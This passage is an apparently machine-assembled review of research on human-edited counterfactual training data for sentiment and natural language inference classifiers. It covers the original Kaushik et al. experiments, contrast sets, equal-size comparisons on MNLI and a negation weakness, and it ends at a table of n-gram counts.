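# Human-Edited Counterfactual Training Data in Language Tasks: The Empirical Record

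## What counterfactually augmented data is and how its value is tested

Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) are training data for text classifiers. They combine ordinary labelled examples with copies that people have edited as little as possible to make a different label correct. For example, a CAD set might include a negative film review and the same review changed just enough to make it positive. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) proposed the method in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hoping that classifiers trained this way would rely less on accidental cues. Later results have been mixed, partly because researchers have compared CAD with quite different alternatives.

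### Why classifiers fail on text from elsewhere

A classifier learns from labelled examples, and ordinary training does not separate patterns that belong to the task from patterns that belong to a particular collection of texts. Suppose that in one collection of film reviews, 70 of the 100 reviews containing the word "horror" are negative. A classifier that treats "horror" as evidence of a negative review will gain accuracy on that collection and on test reviews from the same source (in-domain data). The same rule will lower its accuracy on reviews from a site run by horror fans (out-of-domain data). Kaushik and colleagues found "horror" among the words that their simplest classifiers used as evidence of a negative review.

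"Horror" is a spurious feature here, a part of the text that predicts the label in one dataset without determining it. "Dull" or "a waste of two hours" would be causal features, which determine the label and keep the same relation to it in reviews from any source. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, call these "robust features" and define them by this stable relation to the label.

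*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) takes a broader view of what is spurious. It argues that in a language-understanding task every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, even the one between "amazing" and praise. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear inside a negation or a joke, and would not judge a review by that word alone. On this view, a dataset is better if "amazing" predicts nothing, whereas on Joshi and He's definition such a dataset may have lost something useful. Much of the later argument about CAD is about losses of that sort.

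A model can lose accuracy when it is tested on data from a different source than its training data. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) trained the same neural network design separately on two collections of sentence pairs, SNLI and MNLI. The SNLI-trained network labelled 86.7% of SNLI's test pairs correctly. The MNLI-trained network labelled 60.7% of those pairs correctly, compared with about 72% on MNLI's own tests. Some of the gap must come from unfamiliar wording and different annotation conventions, so completely eliminating reliance on spurious features would probably not close it.

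### What an edit does to the word counts

A seed example is the text that an editor starts from. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) includes a 35-word seed review by a viewer who had high hopes for a film despite "a bad review in the paper". The viewer was "extremely tolerant", sat through all of it and "felt quite sick by the end". The editor made the review positive by changing two words, "tolerant" to "amused" and "sick" to "happy".

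Each of the other 33 words now appears once under the negative label for every time it appears under the positive one. That includes "bad", which describes the newspaper's opinion and so had no bearing on the viewer's. Across a whole dataset the effect looks like this, with invented counts of the reviews that contain each word and one edit per seed:

| Word | Seeds: negative / positive | Edits: negative / positive | Joined set: negative / positive | Share negative, seeds → joined |
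|---|---|---|---|---|
| "horror", which editors leave alone | 70 / 30 | 30 / 70 | 100 / 100 | 70% → 50% |
| "awful", which editors remove or insert | 90 / 10 | 50 / 0 | 140 / 10 | 90% → 93% |
| "wooden" (of acting), which editors leave alone | 80 / 20 | 20 / 80 | 100 / 100 | 80% → 50% |

The arithmetic is general. If an untouched word occurs in *a* negative and *b* positive seeds, the edits supply *b* negative and *a* positive reviews containing it, and the joined set holds *a* + *b* of each. Gardner and colleagues test for such associations with a z-statistic,

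z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p̂ is the share of a word's n occurrences that fall under one label and p₀ is the share expected by chance. For "horror" among the seeds, z is 4, far beyond ordinary luck. In the joined set it is 0.

The row for "wooden" shows a limitation of these counts. Wooden acting is a real reason to dislike a film, but if editors always flip the label by changing some other phrase, the counts for "wooden" follow the same pattern as those for "horror". Pairing cancels the correlation between the label and any word the editors left unchanged, and the counts don't show why they left it unchanged.

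Combining the edits with the originals also matters, because edits alone carry the opposite bias, as the "horror" row shows. Counts in *Competency Problems* partly support this. In edited film reviews by themselves, single words were about as strongly associated with labels as in the originals, but edited yes/no questions from another corpus, BoolQ, showed almost no such association. Every review edit had flipped its label, whereas for the median word in the questions, the label had changed in about 43% of edits. The paper's mathematical analysis favours flipping the label about half the time, though it rests on independence assumptions that the paper calls unrealistic. When edits always flip the label, training on them together with the originals also means that half the examples have flipped labels.

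The same cancellation occurs in natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails, contradicts or leaves open a hypothesis. In an example from Joshi and He, the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. It entails the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something". An editor changes "eating" to "drinking", which makes the hypothesis contradict the premise. A Naive Bayes classifier gives each word a weight equal to the logarithm of the ratio of its frequencies under the two labels. When it is trained on both versions, every unchanged word has a ratio of 1 and therefore a weight of 0, so only "eating" and "drinking" keep any weight. This classifier cannot detect the contradiction created by changing "two children" to "three children" instead.

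Edits can also add patterns. If editors keep inserting the same words, those words become new predictors of the label. Patterns like these, which come from annotators' habits, are called annotation artifacts.

### Three comparisons that give different answers

Suppose a team has 1,000 seed reviews and pays for one edit of each. A new labelled review costs $1 and an edit costs $0.80. The accuracies below are invented, and all are for out-of-domain text.

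| Training set | Examples | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds alone | 1,000 | $1,000 | 70% |
| CAD (seeds plus edits) | 2,000 | $1,800 | 74% |
| Unedited reviews, same number as CAD | 2,000 | $2,000 | 76% |
| Unedited reviews, same cost as CAD | 1,800 | $1,800 | 75.5% |

An additive comparison tests CAD against the seeds alone, and CAD scores four points higher. But the augmented set is twice as large, and more data of almost any kind tends to help. A size-matched comparison removes that advantage by using 2,000 unedited reviews as the baseline, and CAD scores two points lower. A cost-matched comparison uses the 1,800 unedited reviews that $1,800 would buy, and CAD scores a point and a half lower.

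The cost-matched result depends on the price of an edit. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, express that price as a ratio r, the cost of an edit divided by the cost of a new example. For C clusters, each made up of one seed and c − 1 edits, the budget in units of one new example is

b = (1 + (c − 1)r) × C.

Here c is 2, C is 1,000 and r is 0.8, which gives 1,800. If edits cost $0.20, the same CAD set would cost $1,200. If 1,200 unedited reviews yielded 72%, CAD would be two points better in the cost-matched comparison but still worse in the size-matched one. The two comparisons are the same when r = 1. The real value of r is disputed. Khashabi and colleagues estimated about a third for their own questions, while Joshi and He cite later work that found edits about as expensive as new examples.

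The additive comparison is useful when a team can't get more real examples, as may happen with a language that has little written material or a product with few users. It shows such a team whether editing the examples it has is better than doing nothing. The size-matched comparison isolates the original claim, that a classifier learns something from an edited example that it doesn't learn from a fresh one. For anyone with a budget and a supply of fresh text, the cost-matched comparison should be decisive.

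### The corpora and the models

The sentiment experiments start from the IMDb corpus, distributed by Stanford, which has 25,000 strongly positive or negative film reviews for training and another 25,000 for testing.

NLI seeds usually come from SNLI, a corpus of 570,152 sentence pairs that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) presented in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Crowdworkers saw a photo caption, without the photo, and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Williams and colleagues collected the 433,000 pairs in MNLI in much the same way, but took the premises from ten kinds of speech and writing, from telephone calls to travel guides. This makes MNLI a convenient out-of-domain test for models trained on SNLI. Both corpora are still in use; *Lost in Inference* (2024) applies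 them to large language models.

*BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) presents a dataset of 16,000 yes/no questions that people typed into Google, such as "Has the UK been hit by a hurricane?", each with a Wikipedia paragraph that contains the answer. Always answering "yes" would be right about 62% of the time, so accuracies in the sixties are unimpressive. MultiRC, from *Looking Beyond the Surface* (Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2018), has about 6,000 questions that a reader can answer only by combining several sentences. Its yes/no questions can serve as an out-of-domain test for models trained on BoolQ.

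*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is a fact-checking corpus of 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences and then altered them in ways such as paraphrase, negation and substitution. Annotators also labeled claims as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or undecidable from it. The corpus therefore contained human-altered claims before anyone added counterfactual edits to it.

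The models fall into a few families. Bag-of-words classifiers, such as Naive Bayes, use only which words occur and how often. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes words in order and keeps a running summary of the earlier ones. BERT, which Google released in 2018, first learns to fill in missing words across a very large amount of unlabelled text and is then trained briefly on labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning. RoBERTa keeps BERT's basic design but trains longer on more text. Generative large language models, such as those in the GPT series, learn to predict the next word and can perform a classification task from a written instruction, with or without fine-tuning. The word-count argument fits Naive Bayes closely, but it is at best a rough guide for the pretrained models, because they have already learned associations from other text and can use combinations of words.

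### Contrast sets: the same kind of edit used as a test

Minimal edits can also help test models. After finishing a dataset, its creators can slightly edit some test examples, usually changing the label, and check whether a model's answer changes too. Gardner and colleagues call the edited examples a contrast set. Formally, a contrast set is any sample of correctly labelled inputs x′ within a small distance of a test example x, d(x, x′) < ε. In practice, experts decide what counts as a small change without computing d.

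Contrast sets are also meant to catch models that rely on accidental patterns in the data. In SNLI, for example, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in entailment examples in either the training or the test data, so a model that exploits this scores well on the ordinary test. The contrast-set paper therefore reports consistency as well as accuracy. Consistency is the percentage of sets in which a model labels every example correctly, including the original.

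They built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested strong models of the time that had been trained only on the original data. BERT's accuracy on IMDb fell from 93.8% on the original reviews to 84.2% on the edited ones, with a consistency of 77.8%. RoBERTa's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 86.1% to 71.1%, with a consistency of 59.0%, though over only 70 sets. It seems unlikely that the edited IMDb reviews were simply harder, since people scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edits. These people were the researchers themselves, who were never tested on examples they had written, and they checked only four of the ten datasets. Human scores fell by 6.8 points on one of the four, a reading test named Quoref, so added difficulty may explain part of the drop there.

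None of this establishes that similar edits make good training data. A test has to expose a fault, and a few hundred well-aimed edits can do that. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power": a failure shows that the model is wrong near that example, but a pass does not show that it is right, because annotators cannot write every possible neighbour. This incompleteness does more damage in training, where any phrase that no editor changes is affected as "wooden" was in the table above.

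Editors' habits also have different effects in testing and training. If every editor turns entailment into contradiction by inserting "not", a test made of those edits will catch a model that ignores "not". But training on the edits will teach a model that "not" signals contradiction, and that model will then pass a test by the same editors and fail wherever "not" doesn't signal contradiction. The contrast-set team kept its edits out of training because they could similarly give a model more shortcuts. The habit of inserting "not" is well documented. In trials for FEVER, Thorne and colleagues found that most annotators had difficulty producing negations that went beyond adding "not", and redesigned the annotation screen to discourage the habit.

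Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's own authors write its contrast sets, working from a list of the phenomena the dataset should cover. Three annotators spent about 70 hours on 588 film reviews, or about seven minutes per review. The CAD sets for IMDb, SNLI and BoolQ came from crowdworkers, who had no such list. Despite its negative result for training on crowdsourced edits, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) still recommends edits of this kind for building tests.

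## The first experiments: edited film reviews and sentence pairs

Kaushik and colleagues released their paper in September 2019, revised it in February 2020 and presented it that year at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They paid people to edit a few thousand film reviews and sentence pairs, trained classifiers with and without the edits, and tested them on original and edited text. They also tested the review classifiers on text from other websites, and those results provide most of the evidence for the method. They did not run a similar test for the sentence pairs.

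### What the editors were meant to isolate

Kaushik and colleagues took the distinction between spurious and other features from the study of causation. They call an association between a feature and a label spurious when it comes from a common cause and neither one affects the other. Suppose that studios make horror films cheaply and that cheap films tend to disappoint. The word "horror" would then turn up in negative reviews, but replacing it with "comedy" would not change the reviewer's verdict.

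To find out which words in a negative review convey its verdict, researchers would ideally compare it with the review the same person would have written after enjoying the film. Nobody can collect that review, so the researchers asked other people to imagine it by editing the original. The editors had to make a given new label correct, keep the text coherent and change nothing unnecessarily. The last condition is essential because it keeps most words unrelated to the verdict in both versions, where they appear equally under both labels. If a worker discarded the text and wrote a new positive review of a romance, the new label would be correct, but that balance would be lost.

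### Editing the reviews

The editors were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Kaushik and colleagues admitted only US residents who had completed at least 500 tasks with an approval rate above 97%. In total, 713 people took part across both datasets, and the final data include work by 518 of them.

To keep the job manageable, the researchers dropped the longest fifth of IMDb's training reviews. They drew 2,500 reviews, half of them positive, from the remaining 20,000 and had two workers edit each one. Over four weeks, the researchers inspected every edited review by hand and rejected about 2%, either as spam or because the sentiment had not changed. Sixty of the original reviews had no acceptable edit. For each of the other 2,440, the researchers picked one edit at random, which gave 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing.

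Reading through the results, they found eight common kinds of edit:

| Kind of edit | Original wording | Edited wording |
|---|---|---|
| Recasting fact as hoped for | "is fantastic" | "is supposed to be fantastic" |
| Suggesting sarcasm | "deep and realistic view" | "'deep' and 'realistic' (who are they kidding?) view" |
| Inserting modifiers | "Atlantis' landscape" | "Atlantis' predictable landscape" |
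| Replacing modifiers | "highly fascinating" | "highly expected" |
| Inserting phrases | "hardly any action" | "hardly any action (or reason to continue watching past 10 minutes)" |
| Diminishing via qualifiers | "more and more intriguing" | "only slightly more intriguing" |
| Differing perspectives | "not all of the story makes full sense" | "some of the story makes sense" |
| Changing ratings | "3 stars out of 10" | "8 stars out of 10" |

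The list doesn't give frequencies, so sarcasm may be rare and plain substitution common. Word counts suggest that substitution may indeed have been common. When workers made a negative review positive, the words they most often removed included "bad", "worst", "waste" and "nothing", and the ones they most often inserted included "great", "good", "best" and "amazing". These words mean much the same in a review of a restaurant or a toaster, which is relevant to the tests on other websites.

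Two people editing the same review mostly changed different parts of it. The researchers recorded every position in the original where each worker had replaced or inserted something, then divided the number of positions both workers had changed by the number at least one had changed (the Jaccard similarity). The overall figure was 25.5%, about what two workers would get if each changed ten places and four of those were the same. Agreement fell from 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) to 16.2% for those of more than 300.

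The measure is harsh, since two workers who insert the same sarcastic aside a few words apart count as disagreeing. Even so, it suggests that a review usually has several different minimal edits, of which the dataset keeps one. A phrase that the other worker thought decisive will often appear unchanged under both labels, as happened to "wooden" in the invented word counts earlier.

### Editing the sentence pairs

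For natural language inference, Kaushik and colleagues drew 2,500 pairs from SNLI, with equal numbers of entailments, contradictions and neutral pairs. In one task, workers edited the hypothesis and left the premise alone, once for each of the two labels that the pair did not have. In a separate task, workers edited the premise and left the hypothesis alone, again once for each label. Every seed therefore has four edited versions, as in this invented example:

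| Version | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | A man plays a guitar on a corner. | A man is making music. | Entailment |
| Revised hypothesis | A man plays a guitar on a corner. | A man is making music for money. | Neutral |
| Revised hypothesis | A man plays a guitar on a corner. | A man is making dinner. | Contradiction |
| Revised premise | A man holds a guitar on a corner. | A man is making music. | Neutral |
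| Revised premise | A man sleeps on a corner. | A man is making music. | Contradiction |

Three other workers then checked each edited pair. The researchers accepted their judgment when it was unanimous and otherwise decided themselves. They kept a seed only if all four of its edits passed, which removed about 9% of the data. That left 6,664 edited pairs for training, 800 for tuning and 1,600 for testing. Premise edits made up half of each set. The training edits and their 1,666 seeds together form a CAD set of about 8,300 pairs.

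In pilot runs, workers took about five minutes to edit a review and four to edit a sentence. They earned $0.65 per edit, which at those speeds came to $7.80 an hour for reviews and $9.75 for sentences. Each check paid $0.15. The whole project cost $10,778.14.

The checks did not remove every doubtful label. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, showed a sample of the human-edited pairs to new annotators, who did not see the seeds. A majority vote of three gave the intended label to 82.6% of the pairs, and to only 73.4% of those meant to change from contradiction to neutral. Two labels must be defensible in some of these cases, because the majority gave 88.2% of the pairs a label other than the seed's. Still, about one edit in six has a label that new readers would not choose, which affects both training and testing. Researchers still use the pairs as test material, and *Parallel Universes,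 Parallel Languages* (2026) extended them to other languages for that purpose.

### Film reviews: results on IMDb

One of the simplest classifiers in the study is the linear support vector machine (SVM), which gives every word a weight and adds up the weights. Each cell below gives a classifier's accuracy on the 488 original test reviews, followed by its accuracy on the edited versions.

| Training reviews | SVM | Naive Bayes | LSTM | BERT |
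|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 / 51.0 | 74.9 / 47.3 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,700 edits | 58.3 / 91.2 | 50.9 / 88.7 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| CAD (3,400) | 83.7 / 87.3 | 86.1 / 91.2 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 / 54.3 | 82.4 / 48.2 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 / 60.9 | 84.3 / 42.8 | 86.3 / 68.0 | 93.2 / 88.3 |
| 19,000 originals and 1,700 edits | 87.8 / 76.2 | 85.2 / 48.4 | 88.7 / 79.5 | 93.2 / 93.9 |

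After training on 1,700 original reviews, the SVM classifies 80.0% of original reviews correctly but only 51.0% of edited ones, which is no better than chance. An edited review keeps most of the original's words, and their combined weight in the SVM's score exceeds that of the few words the editor changed. BERT's accuracy falls only from 87.4% on original reviews to 82.2% on edited ones. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that pretraining exposed BERT to a lot of text in which the spurious patterns of film reviews did not hold.

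An SVM trained jointly on originals and edits does well on both, scoring 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on edits. BERT reaches 88.5% and 95.1%. The fair baseline is the same models trained on 3,400 originals. Compared with that baseline, CAD lowers accuracy on originals by 1.4 points for the SVM and 1.7 for BERT, but raises it by 1.1 for the LSTM and 3.7 for Naive Bayes. With 488 test reviews, one standard error is about 1.6 points, so there is little sign of a consistent loss or gain. On edits, CAD raises accuracy by 33 points for the SVM and 9 for BERT.

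A high score on the edited reviews is weak evidence that a classifier has stopped using spurious features. The test edits came from the same pool of workers as the training edits, and the second row of the table suggests that these workers' habits are easy to learn. An SVM trained only on edits classifies 91.2% of the test edits correctly, while an SVM trained on as many originals classifies 80.0% of original reviews correctly.

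The SVM's weights are more direct evidence. After training on originals only, its most heavily weighted words included "horror", "romance" (as a positive word), and uninformative words such as "will", "my" and "has". After joint training, the genre words were no longer among the most heavily weighted. In the first version of the paper, Kaushik and colleagues called jointly trained models "insensitive" to genre, but the abstract published at ICLR uses the more cautious "less sensitive".

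The last row of the table shows how this depends on pairing. Most of the 19,000 originals have no edited partner, so their word counts stay unbalanced, and adding 1,700 edits raises Naive Bayes accuracy on edited reviews only from 42.8% to 48.4%. The same edits raise BERT's accuracy from 88.3% to 93.9% with no loss on the originals, so its improvement can't come only from balanced word counts.

Kaushik and colleagues also trained models on reviews from which they had deleted every phrase that an editor had changed, then tested them on intact reviews. The SVM still reached 57.8%, Naive Bayes 59.1% and the LSTM 60.2%, while BERT, at 49.2%, did slightly worse than guessing. The researchers conclude that the "potentially immaterial" remainder of a review contains a substantial signal. They are right to say "potentially", because the experiment can't separate features such as genre, which presumably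 provide some of that signal, from any real reasons for liking or disliking a film that the editor didn't need to change.

A classifier could also do well on both halves of the test without giving up any spurious feature. It could work out whether a review has been edited and then apply opposite rules, counting "horror" as negative in an original and as positive in an edit. To see whether this was possible, the researchers trained models to distinguish originals from edits. BERT was right 77.3% of the time and the two bag-of-words classifiers a little under 70%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the edits evidently leave traces. That doesn't prove that the sentiment classifiers used them, but only a test on unedited text could address the worry.

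### Film reviews: results on other websites

The first version of the paper had no out-of-domain test. The ICLR version added three, on Amazon reviews, Twitter posts and Yelp reviews. The comparison is size-matched, with 3,400 training reviews on each side: 1,700 seeds with their edits against 3,400 unedited reviews. Five models and three sources make 15 comparisons, and CAD wins 14 of them. The exception is ELMo on Amazon. (ELMo is an older pretrained model that gives each word a representation based on its sentence.)

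BERT's accuracy rises from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp. These gains also count against the suspicion that the classifier learns opposite rules for originals and edits. The Amazon reviews were unedited, so such a classifier should have treated them much like original film reviews and gained nothing.

One flaw in these tests came out later. In a footnote, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, mention that the out-of-domain test sets had unequal numbers of positive and negative examples. This matters because a classifier can gain accuracy on a mostly positive test set simply by answering "positive" more often. The follow-up paper repeats the comparison on balanced sets, with four models (an SVM, Naive Bayes, an LSTM and BERT) and again with 3,400 training reviews on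 each side. CAD wins all 12 comparisons, by between 1.7 and 10.2 points. For BERT the two rounds look like this:

| Test source | First tests: originals → CAD | Balanced tests: originals → CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 80.0 → 85.1 (+5.1) | 80.0 → 83.3 (+3.3) |
| Twitter | 79.3 → 82.9 (+3.6) | 72.6 → 82.8 (+10.2) |
| Yelp | 85.3 → 89.4 (+4.1) | 84.3 → 86.6 (+2.3) |

So the label mix does not explain the advantage, but the size of the gain is unstable. BERT's gain shrinks by roughly a third on Amazon and nearly half on Yelp, the two sources most like film reviews. On Twitter it almost triples, mainly because the baseline does much worse there.

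*CREST* (2023) provides outside support, reporting that human-edited reviews improved a different classifier, SPECTRA, on every out-of-domain set tried. The size-matched results of 2020 are stronger evidence, because *CREST* added the edited reviews to the training data and so also made it larger. The 2020 results show that, for sentiment and at this scale, an edited copy of a review can be more useful for training than a new review.

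The results don't show why the classifiers improved. They may have given less weight to genre words and other incidental features of the film reviews. They may also have learned from the many words workers added, such as "great" and "worst", that carry the same sentiment on any website. Either would produce gains on Amazon and Yelp, but the second has less to do with removing spurious features than with adding examples of general-purpose sentiment words.

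A more practical gap is that neither paper reports how models trained on 19,000 original reviews do on Amazon, Twitter or Yelp, with or without the 1,700 edits. IMDb's full training set is free, so nobody who wanted a sentiment classifier for Yelp would stop at 3,400 originals. On IMDb itself, going from 3,400 to 19,000 lifts BERT from 90.2% to 93.2%. If the larger set of originals did as well as CAD on the other three datasets, the edits would have been a costly substitute for free data.

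### Sentence pairs: results on SNLI

For the sentence pairs, the researchers fine-tuned BERT on several training sets and measured its accuracy on original pairs, pairs with a revised premise and pairs with a revised hypothesis.

| Training pairs | Original | Revised premise | Revised hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 originals | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 3,300 revised premises | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
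| 3,300 revised hypotheses | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| CAD (8,300) | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

In the size-matched comparison, BERT trained on CAD scores 4.3 points lower on ordinary SNLI pairs than BERT trained on 8,300 original pairs, a larger in-domain drop than for film reviews. It scores 20.0 points higher on revised premises but only 3.5 points higher on revised hypotheses.

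The contrast is sharper with the full SNLI training set. BERT trained on its 500,000 unedited pairs scores higher than a model trained on CAD on revised hypotheses (74.3% against 69.6%), but ten points lower on revised premises. Revised hypotheses seem to behave much like ordinary SNLI data. A model trained on them alone scores 71.9% on original pairs, about the same as one trained on the seed pairs. This makes sense, since SNLI's crowdworkers also wrote the original hypotheses to fit a given premise and label. Editing the premise is a different task, and it exposes a particular weakness of the corpus.

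### Guessing the label without the premise

In SNLI, a model can often predict whether the hypothesis follows from the premise without seeing the premise, which shouldn't be possible. Gururangan and colleagues (2018) found that a simple classifier gets about 67% of the corpus right from the hypothesis alone, helped by cues such as negation and vague wording. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) shows that the weakness persists. ELECTRA-Small, a small pretrained model, reached 61.6% on hypotheses alone, where guessing would give about 33%, and 89.4% with both sentences.

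Premise edits defeat this shortcut by construction. In the guitar example, "A man is making music" appears three times, once under each label. A model that reads only the hypothesis must give the same answer all three times, and so is right exactly once. The same reasoning predicts its score on the revised premises by themselves. If its answer is right for the seed, it is wrong for both edits, since neither has the seed's label. If its answer is wrong for the seed, it is right for one of the two edits. A model that is right about a share *a* of the seeds will therefore score

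(1 − *a*)/2

on the revised premises. Kaushik and colleagues trained an LSTM on the hypotheses of the full SNLI training set, and it was right about 69.0% of original pairs. The formula gives 15.5% for the revised premises, and the measured score was 15.4%. A score that far below chance looks alarming, but it follows automatically from the way the test works. It also explains why BERT does so badly on revised premises after ordinary training: to the extent that it relies on the hypothesis, it is not merely guessing but picking a label that the editors have ruled out.

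In training, too, a hypothesis-only model gets contradictory feedback, because each seed pair and its revised-premise versions share a hypothesis but have different labels. An LSTM trained only on the hypotheses in the CAD set labels 44.0% of original pairs correctly, compared with 60.2% when trained on the same number of unedited hypotheses. Always choosing the most common label would score 34.7%.

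The shortcut is therefore still worth about nine points. Kaushik and colleagues attribute them mainly to the original pairs, because an LSTM trained on the edits without the originals drops to 32.4%. The label counts suggest that the revised hypotheses contribute too. Across the seeds and revised premises, each original hypothesis appears equally often with every label, so any cue left in the joined set must come from the hypotheses that workers rewrote, each of which has only one label. The LSTM trained on all of SNLI's hypotheses also labels 53.2% of the revised hypotheses correctly without their premises, so the editors must have reintroduced some of the old cues, such as "no", which is among the words they most often inserted to create a contradiction.

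Traces of editing are less of a concern in the sentence pairs than in the film reviews. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell original pairs from edited ones, it scored 64.8% with revised premises and 69.7% with revised hypotheses. Always answering "edited" would have scored 66.7%, since two-thirds of the examples were edits.

The inference experiments have no counterpart to the Amazon and Yelp tests. All three test sets come from SNLI, and two of them consist of edits made under the same instructions as the training data. The follow-up paper evaluates inference models on MNLI, but it trains them on SNLI pairs with some words replaced at random, not on the edited pairs. No one tested whether the edits help a model with sentence pairs from another source until Huang, Liu and Bowman did so in October 2020.

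## Comparisons at equal dataset size

Huang and colleagues tested the edited sentence pairs out of domain and presented the results in November 2020 at a workshop on negative results in language processing. They found that models trained on CAD did no better on pairs from a new source than models trained on the same number of unedited pairs. The edited film reviews have done somewhat better in later equal-size tests, but for pretrained models the average gains are only a point or two, well below those of 2020, and one researcher found a large loss.

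### Sentence pairs from a new source

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, the smaller of RoBERTa's two standard versions, on three kinds of training set: the full CAD set of 8,300 pairs, its 1,700 seed pairs alone, and a random sample of 8,300 unedited SNLI pairs. They drew five such samples so that the result wouldn't depend on a single draw. Because results also vary from run to run when fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, they trained the model 20 times in each round, with random seeds and randomly chosen learning rates and batch sizes, and compared medians.

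Huang and colleagues tested their models on MNLI's 20,000 validation pairs. Models trained on counterfactually augmented data (CAD) had a higher median accuracy than models trained on the seed pairs alone, but no higher than models trained on the same number of unedited SNLI pairs. Adding edited pairs therefore helped, but adding fresh SNLI pairs would have helped at least as much. Khashabi and colleagues had already found a similar result with yes/no questions.

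*PairCFR* (2024) is mainly about a new training method, but it includes the same equal-size comparison with several models and averages seven runs for each. Each cell in the table below gives accuracy after training on unedited pairs, then accuracy after training on CAD. "Matched" MNLI pairs come from the same five genres as MNLI's own training data and "mismatched" pairs from five others, but both are new to a model trained only on SNLI. Sentence-BERT here is a compact relative of BERT designed for comparing sentences.

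| Model | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched | Negation test | Word-overlap test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.4 → 58.5 | 59.4 → 60.8 | 41.0 → 35.4 | 50.8 → 54.7 |
| RoBERTa | 70.4 → 70.4 | 71.3 → 70.8 | 52.5 → 45.8 | 61.8 → 64.8 |
| Sentence-BERT | 53.9 → 55.9 | 55.9 → 58.7 | 45.2 → 35.1 | 48.3 → 54.9 |

On MNLI, RoBERTa's results follow the same pattern as in 2020, with CAD making no difference on one half and lowering accuracy by half a point on the other. BERT gains a little over a point, and Sentence-BERT gains two to three. On ordinary SNLI pairs, CAD lowers the accuracy of all three models by between four and five and a half points.

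Two other groups found effects in opposite directions. Joshi and He found that RoBERTa scored 70.0% on MNLI when trained with CAD and 73.8% with unedited pairs. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) reports that CAD generally beat the same amount of unedited data in both sentiment and inference, except with an LSTM on inference. But its experimenters kept whichever version of a model did best on the training data, which favours models that memorise. Huang and colleagues used held-out pairs to decide when to stop training and repeated the comparison far more often, so their tie is the better estimate for RoBERTa.

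### The Negation test

Huang and colleagues also tested their models on two sets of challenge examples. Naik and colleagues (2018) built one from MNLI, in six parts that each target a known weakness, such as antonyms, spelling errors or numbers. The other is part of GLUE, a suite of language tests, and covers broader abilities such as logic and world knowledge. CAD and unedited pairs again gave similar results on most parts.

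The exception was Negation, which adds the phrase "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis without changing the correct label. RoBERTa models trained on CAD did worse here than those trained on the unedited pairs, and also worse than those trained on the seeds alone. The second result is a more serious failure than a tie on MNLI because the CAD set includes the seeds, so adding the edited examples made RoBERTa easier to mislead.

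Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits had strengthened a link between negation words and contradiction that the seeds already contained. To check this, Joshi and He counted the labels of hypotheses with "no", "not" or "n't". Contradiction was the most common label among the seeds, and its share grew when they included the edits. In their equal-size test, accuracy on Negation was 57.5% with unedited pairs and 49.6% with CAD.

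Joshi and He also tested ordinary MNLI pairs whose hypothesis contains a negation word but doesn't contradict the premise, because people don't normally end sentences with "and false is not true". Accuracy on these pairs was 63.3% after training on unedited pairs and 55.7% after training on CAD, so CAD also lowered accuracy on the kind of sentences people actually write.

The results in *PairCFR* point the same way, with losses of 5.5 to 10.2 points on Negation. BERT's 35.4% is close to the one-third that a model would score by answering "contradiction" every time. The word-overlap test is a useful control because it appends "and true is true", which is just as irrelevant but contains no negation word. CAD raises accuracy on that test by three to seven points, although scores vary a lot between runs. The losses on Negation evidently come from the word "not" rather than from having irrelevant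 text at the end of a sentence.

### What the phrase counts show

To see how much variety the edits had added, Huang and colleagues counted distinct n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words.

| Training set | Examples | Single words | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 1,700 | 3,500 | 13,000 | 19,900 | 21,500 |
| CAD | 8,300 | 4,800 | 21,600 | 36,300 | 42,500 |
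| Unedited SNLI | 8,300 | 6,200 | 30,400 | 52,300 | 60,200 |

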